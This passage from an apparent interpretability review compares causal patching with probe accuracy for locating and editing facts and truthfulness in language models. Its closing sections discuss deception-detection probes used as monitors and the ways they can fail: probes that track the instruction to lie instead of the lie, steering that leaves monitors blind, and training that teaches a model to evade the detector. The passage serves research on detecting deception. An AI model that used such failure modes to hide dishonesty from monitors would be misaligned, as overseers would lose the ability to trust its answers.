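*Encoded Early, Used Late* proposes that the gap between the most readable layer and the first influential one grows with how much the model has to infer. It suggests testing this by stating the partner's expertise more and more explicitly. The shuffling results don't easily fit this explanation, because those models also had to infer the order of the objects but showed no comparable gap. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so all of these explanations remain guesses.

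### Does causal localisation help with editing?

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of a single MLP layer.

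Edits were no more successful at layers where tracing showed a strong effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer, and little was left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average across these combinations, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on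 ROME's high success rate.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer stores. In their view, tracing still helps show where the model carries a fact, but where to change it is a different question. Tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it uses that token. A patch-then-probe study adds a vector to hidden states instead of changing weights, which is closer to what patching does, so its interventions may depend more on the location, though this still needs testing in each case.

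### Does a successful intervention confirm the location?

Wang and Veitch examined the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a claim about location. They selected the 16 attention heads with the highest probe accuracy and added a difference-of-means direction to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same procedure did significantly worse on 16 sets of random heads, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

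They then replaced the difference of means with an intervention trained to produce truthful answers. At the selected heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well, none of which had high probe accuracy. If intervening at so many locations can produce the behaviour, success at one is weak evidence that the model represents truthfulness there.

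The random heads may have failed at first because their directions were poor. If true and false answers hardly differ at some head, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and adding it won't help wherever the head is. Similarly, when a patch-then-probe study compares selected and unselected states, a weak effect at an unselected state might mean only that the probe's direction was badly estimated there. Training an intervention at both kinds of state would help to show whether the weak effect comes from a poor direction or from a state that matters little. But Wang and Veitch selected their heads by probe accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether heads selected by patching would outperform random ones.

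### Which choice gives probes that generalise?

None of the studies discussed here compares how well probes transfer to new kinds of text when trained at states chosen by patching versus states chosen by probe accuracy. Marks and Tegmark's data would suit such a test. Using the city statements, a researcher could select one state by patching and another by probe accuracy, then fit the same kind of probe at each. The researcher could then compare the probes' accuracy on Spanish translations and number comparisons, as well as the effect of adding each probe's direction.

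The two probes might classify new statements about equally well. In the LessWrong sweep of a 13B model, probes at many layers transferred nearly as well as the best one, so a patch-selected layer within that range would probably do no worse. The probes might differ more in the interventions, because a probe can be accurate at a layer that later computation no longer uses.

### When the aim is detection

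The case for correlation is strongest when the researcher wants a detector. A deception probe, for example, monitors a model's hidden states and flags answers that are likely to be dishonest. It needs to give correct warnings about new answers, and it can do so using a signal that the model never uses.

Choosing the layer by patching could make a detector much worse. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, a probe for the partner's expertise would work at layer 8, where patching had almost no effect, but would be nearly useless at layer 40, where patching did have an effect. In Huang and Chang's model, the object tokens give accurate counts only in the final layers, after they have stopped affecting the answer.

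Patching is also hard to apply to deception. A lie can span several sentences, so there may be no single pair of answer tokens to compare. Prompts that produce honest and dishonest answers often differ in length and instructions. A linear probe needs only labelled examples, and once trained, it adds one multiplication per number in the hidden state to the model's normal run.

A layer sweep for a detector should use texts like those the detector will be used on. Ying and colleagues' truth probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, so high accuracy on simple statements is not enough. The researcher can choose the layer by accuracy on kinds of deception left out of training, then test the detector on other kinds that were used neither to train it nor to choose the layer.

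Ignoring causation is still risky, because a signal that a probe can read may not stay linked to the behaviour. A probe trained on answers from models told to lie might detect the instruction instead of the lie, and would then miss a model that deceives without being told to. Patching could help expose this problem. If copying a hidden state changes the probe's score but leaves the answer just as dishonest, the probe may be tracking something other than the deception.

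Some interventions also change behaviour without changing what a monitor can read. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, function vectors changed the output of Llama and Gemma models on tasks that the logit lens couldn't read, but the lens's readings barely changed. Wang and Veitch caution that probe-selected heads may not be a reliable place to monitor truthfulness, since changes at unrelated heads can alter it. A probe trained on the residual stream might catch changes that these methods miss, but neither study tested one for that purpose.

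The risk could be greater if developers train a model to avoid setting off the detector. Training could remove a signal the model doesn't use without making it any more honest, but removing a signal it relies on should also change its behaviour. If this hypothesis is right, it is a reason to prefer causally selected states even for detection, though probes trained on them would still have to be accurate.
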